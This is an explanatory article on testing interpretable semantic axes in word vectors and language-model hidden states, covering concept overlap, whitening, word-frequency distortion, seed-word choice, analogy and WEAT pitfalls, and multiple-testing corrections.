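Kindness and goodness overlap in people's ratings as well as in word vectors. Osgood and colleagues found that three factors accounted for much of the variation in semantic differential ratings across dozens of scales: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later surveys found the same three factors in some 30 language communities. Evaluation usually explains the most variation, so almost any axis that involves approval or disapproval will partly measure it.

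How much two scales overlap also depends on what people are rating. In *Two Types of Factors in the Analysis of Semantic Differential Attitude Data* (Mayerberg and Bean, 1978), 311 education students rated six mathematical topics, such as algebra and statistics, on 14 scales that all seemed to express evaluation. A student's general attitude to a topic affected most of the scales. But *simple* and *easy* also formed a group separate from *valuable*, *meaningful*, *important* and *useful*, and the *good*-*bad* scale belonged to neither group. Two axes that nearly coincide over a mixed vocabulary may therefore differ for school subjects, so a user should check the overlap on the kind of words the axis will score.

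### The same overlap in language models

Two studies looked for this structure in language models. Kozlowski and colleagues used the fixed input vectors of Gemma 3 models, and *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* used hidden states from two Llama models. The second study gave the models four prompts asking them to describe or define a word, and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens. Both studies took their ratings from the same survey of 1,750 people in the United States, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale.

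| | Input vectors | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Words and scales | 301 words, 28 scales | 360 words, 32 scales |
| Correlation between axis scores and ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to above 0.8 |
| Variance of the words' scores in the first three components | 40 to 55% | over 70% |
| Variance of the axis vectors in the first three components | – | over 45% (3B model), over 33% (70B model) |

If 28 scales were unrelated, three components would explain 11 percent of the variance. With only 301 words, chance correlations would raise this to about 17 percent, far below the observed figures. Word vectors also spread unevenly through the space, which makes scores on any set of axes more correlated. Null axes built from random word pairs would show how much of the overlap comes from this unevenness.

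The overlap also matches the pattern in people's ratings. For every pair of scales, Kozlowski and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's ratings and the correlation between the axis scores. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, these two sets of correlations correlated at 0.82, which random overlap would not produce.

The match was closest for evaluation. The first component ran from bad to good in the survey and in all three Gemma models. The second Gemma component ran from words like *plain* to words like *spicy*, which is closer to vibrancy than to potency, and the third roughly matched activity. In the hidden states, too, only the first component closely matched its survey counterpart, although the three components together captured much of what the survey's three captured.

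Both studies then tested whether the overlap affects what a model writes. Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's input vector along one axis and asked the model to choose between opposites on another. For example, moving *winter* toward *beautiful* made the model more likely to associate it with *kind*. The shift on the second axis grew in proportion to the cosine between the two axes. In the smallest Gemma model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

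The hidden-state study found the same relationship when it shifted only the hidden states of the word in question. Both the side effects and the intended effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, so this does not show that the larger model separates the concepts better. Steering can therefore show that a model uses a direction, but not that the direction represents only the concept in its label.

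### Whether to remove the overlap

Scores on two axes can go together even if the axes are at right angles. Suppose three words are at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but every word has the same score on both, so the scores correlate perfectly. In general, the covariance between the scores on axes a and b, each of length 1, is

aᵀ Σ b

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. A user should therefore compare both the cosine between two axes and the correlation between the words' scores on them.

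Whitening is a transformation that evens out the spread of the words:

w′ = Σ^(−1/2) w

Whitening shrinks the space in directions where words vary a lot and stretches it where they vary little, until the spread is equal in all directions. The correlation between the scores on two axes then equals the cosine of the angle between the axes.

Suppose the first number in a word's vector measures goodness and has a standard deviation of 3. The second measures what distinguishes kindness from goodness in general and has a standard deviation of 1. The two numbers are uncorrelated. If the good–bad axis is (3, 0) and the kind–cruel axis is (3, 1), their cosine is 0.95, and goodness accounts for 99 percent of the variance in the kind–cruel scores. Whitening divides the first number by 3. The axes become (1, 0) and (1, 1), their cosine falls to 0.71, and goodness accounts for half of the variance in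 the kind–cruel scores.

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed whitening for language models to change one concept with fewer side effects on others. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied whitening to their vectors, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 percent. They concluded that the overlap between concepts is part of what the words mean to people, and that removing it distorts the concepts.

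The drop in correlation does not show whether whitening helped separate kindness from goodness. People's ratings of kindness partly reflect goodness, so an axis that isolates the rest of kindness should correlate with them less. Whitening may also lower the correlation by magnifying noise, because it stretches every direction in which words hardly vary, including those with no useful information. A better test would remove from the kindness ratings whatever the goodness ratings can predict, and then compare how well the ordinary and whitened axes correlate with what is left.

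*The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) is more favourable to whitening, listing it among the simple corrections that make distances and directions in fixed word vectors easier to interpret. Without such corrections, a few dominant directions can distort them. Both views can be right, depending on what the dominant directions contain. They can contain evaluation, which someone predicting how people rate kindness should keep, but they can also contain word frequency, which is seldom part of the concept.

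### Word frequency

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, trained skip-gram, GloVe and FastText on a copy of Wikipedia whose words had been shuffled. Words no longer had meaningful neighbours, but common words still had vectors similar to one another. In the skip-gram vectors, the two directions of greatest variation both followed word frequency, more clearly than with the original text. Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of methods and settings they tried.

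They then tested how this affects a gender score, calculated as a word's cosine with *she* minus its cosine with *he*. They deleted random sentences containing *he* until its count fell from about 12 million to 10,000, while *she* stayed above 3 million. Random deletion does not change which words tend to occur near *he*, so the scores should have stayed about the same.

In GloVe, common words instead moved toward *she* and rare words toward *he*. When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* could score as more male than *wrestler*. In skip-gram, the effect was mainly on common words. The results were similar for *african* and *european* and for *rich* and *poor*, so the problem is not specific to gender. A user can reduce it by choosing seed words that are about equally common at both poles.

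Gender bias scores computed directly from word counts may be less affected by word frequency than scores computed from embeddings. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) tested a score that compares how often words occur together with how often they would by chance. The score leaned slightly male but did not clearly depend on frequency, unlike the scores from skip-gram and GloVe.

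Frequency can even produce a convincing match with outside data. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) analysed 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained word2vec on a mixture of tweets from all areas, then continued training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. For each area, they measured how much more strongly white names were associated with pleasant rather than unpleasant words than Black names were. If all vectors have length 1 and the pleasant and unpleasant word lists are equally long, this score is proportional to the dot product of two axes, one from unpleasant to pleasant words and one from Black to white names.

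The table shows how the score related to five measures of racial attitudes and segregation. The standard controls include poverty, education, population and region. The last column instead controls for the share of Black names among all names in each area's tweets.

| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Share of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
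| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All the relationships in the first two columns were statistically significant, and none in the last column were. Van Loon and colleagues attribute this to people using positive words more often than negative ones, so rare words tend to have vectors near those of negative words. Black names are rare on Twitter where few Black Americans live, so the score indicates bias there regardless of what people write about Black Americans.

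The explanation fits best for implicit bias, where the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.06. It fits less well for segregation, where the coefficient was −0.12 with either set of controls. Three of the five relationships also had the wrong sign from the start, which was an early warning. For example, the word vectors showed less bias in areas where surveys found more racial resentment.

Newer models still have this problem. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that frequency influences the input vectors of language models throughout training, though the study could not fully separate frequency from some of the other factors it tested. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined outlier dimensions, the few coordinates with unusually extreme values in a model's hidden states. Setting them to zero in Pythia-12B made the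 model predict common tokens less often and rare tokens more often. Plisiecki adds that punctuation, capital letters and the way a model splits words into tokens can also dominate the geometry of hidden states. Plisiecki suggests checking that texts with the same meaning but different surface forms have more similar representations than texts that look alike but differ in meaning.

Andric checked for word frequency when naming axes derived from brain recordings. One axis had a correlation of 0.51 with word frequency and a small but significant correlation of 0.11 with how pleasant words are, so Andric treated it as a frequency axis. Another axis separated animate from inanimate words. After Andric removed the effects of frequency, predictability and word length, the two groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations on that axis. On the frequency axis, the same comparison gave a difference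 of only 0.13, which was not significant.

### Logical validity and plausibility

When two concepts usually go together, a user can collect examples in which they don't. Bertolazzi and colleagues did this in their study of how language models confuse valid arguments with plausible ones. For example, the argument "all canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, but its conclusion is false. Including all four combinations of valid or invalid arguments with plausible or implausible conclusions shows which property a model responds to.

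The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly, in percent.

| Argument | Conclusion | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid | Implausible | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid | Plausible | 67.5 | 86.6 |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.0 | 100.0 |

A test with only the first and last rows would have shown almost perfect accuracy. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the bias as the average of two gaps, one for valid arguments and one for invalid ones. For immediate answers, the gaps are 39.1 and 30.5 points, an average of 34.8. Written reasoning reduces the average to just under 10 points.

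The model's internal directions for validity and plausibility were also similar, but some of that similarity could come from grouping the arguments by the model's own biased answers. Its accuracies for immediate answers imply that about 70 percent of the arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with about 35 percent of those it called invalid. The validity direction is the difference between the averages of these two groups, so it includes some plausibility.

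However, this imbalance cannot explain most of the similarity. After written reasoning, the corresponding shares were about 56 and 46 percent, but the cosine was not significantly lower across the models. To remove the imbalance, a user can take the difference between the averages separately for plausible and implausible conclusions, then average the two differences.

With the same style of prompting, bias was about 6 points larger when the cosine was 0.1 higher. The grouping may account for part of this link, because a more biased model produces more unbalanced groups. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models confuse the two concepts because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises, so validity rarely appears there without plausibility.

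The bias can be reduced by adding a multiple of the difference between the average hidden states for judging validity and for judging plausibility. At the best layer, this reduced the bias in Qwen2.5-32B from 34.8 to 7.2 points. But overall accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent, so the correction mostly spread the errors more evenly among the four kinds of argument.

### When the cosine is a poor guide

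A low cosine with a rival axis doesn't prove that an axis is free of the rival concept. In *TOPol*, Gomez, Taibi and Kooistra (2025) searched 9,986 Amazon reviews for directions without naming any concepts first. They sorted the reviews into 14 topics and repeatedly split each topic's hidden states in Gemma 3 4B into two groups. They kept only directions that reappeared when they ran the search separately on two random halves of the reviews, which left 543 axes.

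They then calculated each axis's cosine with the direction from low to high star ratings, ignoring the sign. They also used a separate sentiment classifier to measure how much the reviews at the two ends of each axis differed in sentiment. The cosine and this difference correlated at only 0.243, so the cosine explained under 6 percent of the variance in that difference. Within single topics, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to −0.36.

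One axis in the electronics topic separated reviews of computer equipment from reviews of audio and photographic equipment. Its cosine with the star-rating direction was 0.14, but the two groups differed in sentiment by 0.585, with each review scored from −1 to 1. Customers may have been happier with one kind of product. An axis built from these reviews to separate the two product types would therefore partly predict sentiment, even though it would be nearly perpendicular to the star-rating direction.

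The 6 percent figure probably understates how informative a cosine can be. Gomez and colleagues compared all the directions at layer 16, although many of the axes were clearest at other layers, and they used a classifier trained on tweets, not product reviews. Still, the result supports checking the scores as well as the cosines.

Asking a language model to name an axis cannot replace that check. Gomez and colleagues gave Gemma excerpts and typical words from both ends of each axis and had it complete a description. For 85 percent of the axes, Gemma wrote that one group of reviews was more positive or negative than the other. It did so even for 82 percent of the 106 axes whose cosine with the star-rating direction was below 0.3. Gemma was probably producing the most likely phrase about reviews, regardless of the axis.

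### Estimating several concepts together

Subtracting the average vector of examples without a concept from the average of those with it makes correlated concepts look more alike than they are. Suppose being good adds (1, 0) to a word's vector and being kind adds (0, 1). A list has four words that are both good and kind, four that are neither, one that is only good and one that is only kind. The kind words average (0.8, 1) and the others average (0.2, 0), so the direction for kindness is (0.6, 1). By the same calculation, the direction for goodness is (1, 0.6). The cosine between these directions is 0.88, although the cosine between the true effects is 0.

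Regressing the vectors on both concepts at once solves this problem. For K concepts, the model is

vector ≈ b₀ + y₁b₁ + y₂b₂ + … + y_K b_K

where each y is 1 if the example has the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and each b is the direction for one concept with the others held constant. In the example, the regression recovers (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly. It can do so only because some words on the list have one property without the other. If the good words and the kind words were exactly the same words, no calculation could separate the two effects.

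Zhou and Gerych used this approach for images in ConceptBasis. They used a language model to label which of 256 concepts, such as *animal* or *edible*, appeared in each of 18,211 photographs. They then estimated all 256 directions with ridge regression, which keeps the estimates small and stable when concepts are rare or closely related.

Joint regression separates the estimates, but concepts can still overlap in the space itself, so ConceptBasis also trains small networks that reshape the vectors to push the directions apart. To test the result, Zhou and Gerych added up the directions for ten of an image's attributes and searched for that image among 278 images of unfamiliar objects. The table gives the typical size (root mean square) of the cosine between two directions and how often the right image ranked in the top five.

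| Directions | Typical cosine | Right image in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between group averages | 0.171 | 57.2% |
| Joint regression | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| Joint regression, then forced to right angles | 0 | 65.7% |
| ConceptBasis, with the space reshaped | 0.057 | 72.8% |

Joint regression alone reduced the overlap by about a third but hardly helped the search. Forcing the directions to be at right angles gave about half as much improvement as reshaping the space. Zhou and Gerych call the right-angle method whitening too, although it leaves the image vectors unchanged.

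The group averages detected single concepts in new images better than ConceptBasis did, with an average AUC of 0.907 compared with 0.868. Group averages can use any clue that tends to accompany the concept, such as sky for an airplane. An axis that measures the concept more specifically may therefore do worse on a held-out test, so choosing the most accurate axis can favour the less specific one.

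Joint regression controls only for the listed concepts. Controlling for a near-synonym would remove most of the concept itself, so Zhou and Gerych merged words such as *fuzzy*, *furry* and *hairy* before the regression. The labels may also contain the language model's mistakes.

A user with kindness and goodness ratings for words can run the same regression, using the ratings in place of the yes-or-no labels and word frequency as a third variable. The regression needs far fewer words than fitting an axis to ratings, because it estimates only three effects and a constant for each coordinate. The directions will still be noisy if the list is short, so they also need testing on held-out words.

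### Checking one axis against its rivals

A user can test an existing axis against its most likely rivals without building a new one. For a kind–cruel axis, the obvious rival is good–bad. If a good–bad axis predicts ratings of kindness just as well, the ratings give no evidence that the kindness seeds added anything. A user can run the same test with word frequency as the rival, or with size for an axis meant to measure danger.

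When ratings are available for both concepts, a partial correlation measures how well the axis follows one of them with the other held constant. With a for the axis scores, k for kindness and g for goodness, the formula is

r(a, k given g) = (r_ak − r_ag r_kg) / √((1 − r_ag²)(1 − r_kg²))

In the opening example, the axis correlated at 0.56 with kindness ratings and 0.7 with goodness ratings, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.8 with each other. The partial correlation between the axis and kindness, controlling for goodness, is therefore 0, so the axis contains nothing about kindness beyond goodness. If the axis had correlated with kindness at 0.7 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.33. A small positive value can still be misleading, because controlling for noisy ratings of goodness removes only part of its influence.

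The four combinations of validity and plausibility suggest a similar test with words. *Bargain* and *victory* are good, and *mildew* and *traffic* are bad, but none of them is kind or cruel. An axis specific to kindness should place these good words above the bad ones only about half the time. It should also rank *nurse* above *trophy* and *mildew* above *bully*, since the words in each pair are about equally good or bad but differ in kindness. If the axis orders the first set well and the second set badly, it is measuring goodness.

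Such words can be hard to find because the concepts are correlated. The user should choose them before looking at any scores and have other people rate them on both concepts. If kindness and goodness are perfectly correlated among the words under study, the axis can still be useful for ranking them, but the data can't show which concept it measures.

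## How an untested axis can return the user's own hypothesis

An axis produces a ranking whether or not anyone has tested it. Users choose the label, the seed words and often the words to score before they see the ranking. Each choice can build the answer they expected into the ranking, where it looks like a finding.

### Labels offered as reasons

Mathew and colleagues suggested using POLAR's named coordinates to explain the decisions of other models. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell Christian newsgroup posts from atheist ones. They then took one post of each kind and applied LIME, a method that estimates which inputs mattered most to a single decision. The heavily weighted axes included *criminal*–*pastor*, *backward*–*progressive* and *faithful*–*nihilistic*, and they said these axes agreed well with human understanding. According to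 their text, the Christian post scored −0.15 on *criminal*–*pastor*, which puts it toward *pastor*, and the atheist post lay toward *criminal*.

Their figure shows the reverse, with −0.15 for the atheist post and 0.36, toward *criminal*, for the Christian one. Its headings are probably swapped, because the "atheist" post also leans toward *pastor* on *pastor*–*unbeliever* and toward *faithful* on *faithful*–*nihilistic*. But readers would suspect a swap only because they already expect Christian posts to lean that way. If readers correct an explanation to match the answer they expect, the explanation is not independent evidence for that answer.

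Crime may have had nothing to do with either decision. A post about sermons lies closer to *pastor* than to either *criminal* or *plumber*, so a *plumber*–*pastor* axis might have worked just as well for the classifier. To test whether crime mattered, a user could delete the words about crime and see whether the decisions change. Expectations can also affect which axes researchers discuss. The largest value for either post was 0.53 on *crowd*–*desert*, which Mathew and colleagues did not interpret.

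The POLAR paper also lists the five axes on which certain words have their largest values, as evidence that the axes are easy to understand. For *apple*, these are *apple*–*orange*, *touch*–*vision*, *look*–*touch*, *mobile*–*stationary* and *company*–*loneliness*. The first axis listed for *run* is *run*–*stop*, and the first for *cool* is *cool*–*geek*.

Seed words score high even on a meaningless axis, so finding that *run* is related to running doesn't show whether the axes work. A fair list of axes for a word would leave out every axis that uses that word as a seed.

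*Company*–*loneliness* is more misleading. Someone thinking of the computer maker will read *company* as "business" and count the axis as a success, but here the word was meant as "companionship," since its opposite is *loneliness*.

### Analogies that exclude the unbiased answer

Analogy queries can build the expected answer into the question. To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to X", a program usually computes *doctor* minus *man* plus *woman*. With *he* and *she* instead of *man* and *woman*, word2vec vectors trained on Google News give *nurse*, which became a standard example of gender bias.

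*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) pointed out that the search excludes the three input words here too, so it could not return *doctor*, arguably the unbiased answer. Without this restriction, both versions of the query returned *doctor*, and *man is to computer programmer as woman is to X* returned *computer programmer* instead of *homemaker*.

The restriction exists because ordinary analogies need it. Without it, accuracy on a standard analogy test fell from 74 to 21 percent, mostly because the program returned the word it started from, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The subtraction and addition often move the vector too little for another word to become the nearest. The restriction makes sense when the user wants a different word, as with *king*, but not when the user is asking whether the word should change at all, as with *doctor*.

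Even with a fixed query, the settings affect the answer. Nissim and colleagues searched for a word whose difference from *doctor* runs parallel to the difference between *woman* and *man*. This search limits how far the answer may be from *doctor*, and its original version considered only the 50,000 most frequent words. Depending on the distance limit and the vocabulary size, the answer was *nurse*, *midwife*, *gynecologist*, *doctors* or even *woman*. The original version could not have returned *gynecologist*, which ranks 51,839th by frequency.

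It isn't clear that *gynecologist* is a biased answer either. The word may fit because a gynecologist's patients are women, whatever the doctor's gender. In the same vectors, "man is to doctor as dog is to X" gives *veterinarian*, where the dog is clearly the patient.

In a 2019 paper on racial and religious bias, Thomas Manzini and colleagues meant to ask "black is to criminal as caucasian is to X", but accidentally asked "caucasian is to criminal as black is to X". They found *police* among the top results and reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The vectors had produced the reverse of that analogy, yet the reported version still seemed to support the hypothesis.

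Manzini and colleagues corrected the query in later versions. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce those results, some of the reported words were far down the list. One analogy linked Muslims with *warzone*, which ranked 7,172nd on average across five sets of vectors. With thousands of candidates, someone looking for a stereotype will nearly always find one. Nissim and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the tenth answer also report the nine above it.

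The vectors are still biased, as Nissim and colleagues stress. Gender axes order professions much as human raters do. Projecting *doctor* onto such an axis and comparing it with other occupations shows directly where it falls, which can be about average.

### Seeds that reverse the result

The choice of seed words can also decide the outcome. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed this for the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, then the most common test of bias in word vectors. WEAT gives each word w an association score, with X and Y for the two sets of seed words:

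s(w) = average cosine of w with X − average cosine of w with Y

To compare two groups of words, such as science words and art words, it subtracts one group's average score from the other's and divides by the standard deviation of all the scores. The result is the effect size. If each group has only one word, with scores s₁ and s₂, the standard deviation is half the distance between them, so

effect size = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

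These are the largest possible values, and they appear no matter how small the difference is. The table shows some of the comparisons Ethayarajh and colleagues made with one seed per pole.

| Words compared | Seeds | Difference in scores | Effect size | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *door*, *curtain* | *masculine*, *feminine* | 0.021 | 2 | *door* is more male |
| *door*, *curtain* | *woman*, *man* | 0.071 | 2 | *door* is more female |
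| *dog*, *cat* | *masculine*, *feminine* | 0.063 | 2 | *dog* is more male |
| *dog*, *cat* | *womanly*, *manly* | 0.001 | 2 | *dog* is more female |

WEAT gave all four results a p-value of 0. With one word in each group, there are only two ways to assign the words to the groups, and WEAT counts only assignments that produce a strictly larger difference than the real one. A permutation test should also count the real assignment, which makes the p-value 1/2, so the "highly significant" results provide no evidence.

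Ethayarajh and colleagues chose these seeds to show that WEAT can be manipulated. With longer lists, the effect size is no longer automatically 2, but it still depends on the seeds. Van der Togt and colleagues confirmed that published lists of female seeds can give very different results. A researcher who tries several lists and reports only one can therefore choose the conclusion without inventing any data.

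The seed lists come from many sources, including psychology studies, dictionaries, census data, crowd workers and the researchers' own judgment. Van der Togt and colleagues note that crowd workers may include their own stereotypes in the seeds, and that researchers often reuse lists from earlier studies. An axis built from crowd workers' stereotypes will tend to confirm those stereotypes.

Even with standard seeds, a user can mistake something the model added for a property of the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues used ten familiar gender pairs to compare gender associations in Wikipedia's word counts with those in skip-gram vectors trained on the same text. *Architect* leaned slightly female in the counts (−0.063) but male in the vectors (0.162). *Nurse* leaned female in both, but more strongly in the vectors (−1.047) than in the counts (−0.190). The average strength of the association hardly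 changed for 200 neutral words but rose from 0.253 to 0.450 for 68 words with a gender stereotype. Someone who wants to know how Wikipedia describes architects should check the counts, especially when the vectors give the expected answer.

### Patterns that disappear in other texts

Many users judge an axis by reading its highest-scoring examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that this is unreliable. They ran sentences from four collections through BERT and recorded one final-layer vector per sentence. They then selected the ten sentences with the highest values on a single neuron (one coordinate of the vector) or on a random direction.

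The top Quora questions for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions could reasonably have called it a neuron for song titles.

Annotators looked for patterns in many such sets of ten without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. The table shows how often both annotators of a set found at least one pattern. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of related research, notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the last column gives approximate ones calculated from the counts.

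| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 61–91% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 66–91% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 5–31% |

The patterns in the top-scoring sentences were mostly real, since random sentences rarely showed any. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together in BERT's space, so the far end of almost any direction contains a group of related sentences. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the far end of the same direction holds a different group in each collection. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One averaged 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

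Bolukbasi and colleagues also found evidence that some directions keep their meaning across collections. They divided each collection into fifths by score, instead of reading the top ten sentences, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. In a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 percent by chance. Only 1.9 percent showed one in all four collections. That is far more than chance would produce, but most trends found in one collection did not hold in all the others.

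Directions in newer models can generalise further. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of its 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that features learned from text alone also responded to images of the same concepts. The paper calls this observation very preliminary, but it is still the right kind of evidence because the images were not used to find the features.

Before scoring any sentences from novels, a user who built a danger axis from news articles could write down which ones should score high. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, recommends tests in which the proposed explanation and its rivals predict different results. For the danger axis, such a test could use novels in which dangerous things are small and common.

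### Seeds chosen by their results

A subtler problem arises when researchers choose seeds by how well the seeds predict the outcome under study. Neu and colleagues did this openly and had a reason for it. They wanted to know why English allows *the frozen lake* but not *the played child*. Linguists have long argued that agentive verbs, which describe deliberate actions, resist this construction, while telic verbs, whose events have a natural endpoint, allow it. An earlier study had collected acceptability ratings for 138 verbs in such phrases, but people's ratings of the verbs' agentivity and telicity predicted acceptability poorly.

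Neu and colleagues built an axis for each property instead. They added and removed seed words and checked whether a regression on the resulting scores explained more of the variation in acceptability.

| Axis | Seeds kept | Some of the words left out |
|---|---|---|
| Agentivity | *think*, *you*, *he*, *she*, *causally* against *affected* | *agent*, *deliberate*, *intentional*, *volition*; *patient*, *it* |
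| Telicity | *result*, *effect*, *completely*, *fully*, *eventually* against *still*, *ongoing*, *being*, *acting* | *outcome*, *complete*, *entirely*; *continuous*, *unfolding* |

The agentivity axis thus lost the words that most directly express agentivity and kept three pronouns. Poor predictions led to different seeds, but they would have counted against the theory if the seeds had come from a dictionary definition.

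Neu and colleagues then compared how well the axes and the human ratings of agentivity and telicity predicted the acceptability answers. They used leave-one-out prediction, which meant fitting a model to all the answers but one, predicting the missing answer, and repeating this for every answer. Their accuracy score, based on the probability the model gave to the true answers, improved by 755 with the axes and 233 with the ratings.

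The seeds had already been chosen using all the verbs, so this isn't a test on new data. When one answer is left out, other people's answers about the same verb also remain in the data. The comparison therefore favours the axes, although it doesn't show by how much.

A rough calculation limits the possible advantage. If k candidate words had no relation to acceptability, a regression free to weight them in any way would still explain, on average, a share of

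k / (n − 1)

of the variance in the average acceptability of n verbs. Neu and colleagues name 15 candidates for each axis. With 30 candidates and 138 verbs, the share is 30/137, or 22 percent. Keeping or dropping words is less flexible than weighting them freely, so the real inflation from these candidates should be smaller. It would grow with every further word they tried.

Neu and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that agentivity and telicity are abstract and that researchers don't agree on how to collect ratings for them. They aimed to find the directions that matter for syntax first, and then work out what those directions mean. They also looked for verbs on which the agentivity axis and the human ratings disagreed. *Snore*, *stumble*, *shiver* and *sneeze* scored fairly high on the axis, although people don't usually do these things on purpose. Most of these verbs take a human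 subject, which fits the pronouns among the seeds.

This suggested that the axis measured animacy, the property of being alive, more than intention. Neu and colleagues checked this with the animacy axes they had fitted to ratings of nouns. The axis for how likely a thing is to move improved the predictions by 445, almost as much as the agentivity seeds (467). No other single aspect of animacy improved them by more than 214. This is stronger evidence than the result for the seeds, because the movement axis came from noun ratings that had nothing to do with acceptability. It also changes the conclusion, because being able to move is different from acting deliberately.

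Testing the axes on data that played no part in choosing the seeds would show how much of the original result remains. Neu and colleagues could choose the seeds using half of the verbs, predict the other half, and repeat the process with different splits. They could also keep the present seeds fixed and test them on another construction. *The lake froze solid* is acceptable, but *the child played tired* is not, in the sense that playing made the child tired. In Dutch, the same distinction affects whether a verb takes *have* or *be*. If axes built from the present seeds also predicted these patterns, the seeds would have captured more than the ratings used to choose them.

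### The arithmetic of many tries

Trying many axes has the same effect as trying many seeds. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, a meaningless axis has a 5 percent chance of looking significant. With k independent tries, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

| Meaningless axes tried | Expected false findings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 23% |
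| 20 | 1 | 64% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% |

Someone who tests 100 meaningless axes at the 5% significance level should expect about five apparent findings. With 1,468 such axes, as many as POLAR has, the expected number is about 73. If the axes overlap, the expected number stays the same, but the false findings tend to come in groups. A single accident in the data may then make five related axes seem to confirm one another.

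The simplest correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of axes tried. For 100 axes, each needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less. Five held-out words per pole allow only 252 arrangements, too few for a p-value that small. Seven per pole allow 3,432, which is enough.

In a well-known 2009 demonstration of this problem, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. The result appeared because the analysis tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are random numbers. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, directions in several layers correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number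 of tests should remove these findings.

Even after correction, a result can be well above chance without depending on anything the model learned. A random network also transforms different words into different vectors, and a classifier can often recover some information about the input from them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. To test a danger axis in the hidden states, the user would pass the same seed sentences through both networks and compare the held-out results.

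The paper also suggests randomly rotating the hidden states. This works as a test only if the axis stays fixed, which makes it a random direction relative to the hidden states.

Users rarely count every analysis they try. Someone who considers five seed lists, three sets of vectors and two scoring rules has 30 possible analyses of a single concept, even if they report only one. Psychologists responded to similar problems by registering their plans before collecting or analysing data. A plan for an axis would fix the seeds, the model and layer, the scoring rule, the held-out words, the expected order and what result would count as failure.

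Registering a plan keeps the user from changing the seeds to get the expected result for danger, and readers can see any later change. It doesn't guarantee that the seeds are right, so a registered danger axis may still measure size.

### What interactive tools could show

Several programs let users build axes without writing code. *Parallax* lets them define the axes of a plot with formulas over word vectors, so the axes have stated meanings, unlike those produced by standard methods of reducing a space to two dimensions. *Interactive Visualizations of Word Embeddings for K-12 Students* describes a school tool that lets users define a dimension by entering pairs of opposites, such as *boy* and *girl*.

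Such plots help people see how an axis works, but they look just as orderly for a random direction. If the user labels one end "danger", every dot appears to show how dangerous a word is. A tool could show the uncertainty by recomputing the scores with different seeds. In the earlier safe-to-dangerous example, *tiger* scored −1.58 with one seed pair and −2.00 with the other. The tool could draw a bar between those values instead of a single dot. If the bars of two words overlapped widely, the user would have little reason to interpret their order.

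The tool could also set aside some of the user's words before building the axis, then report how many of them the axis orders correctly, alongside the results for null axes. Twenty null axes are enough for a first check, because an axis that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05. If the axis does no better than the null axes, the tool could display "concept not found" and leave the label off the plot. A failure would mean only that these seeds didn't work in this model. Other seeds might do better, so the tool should also count the attempts and tighten the threshold as they add up.

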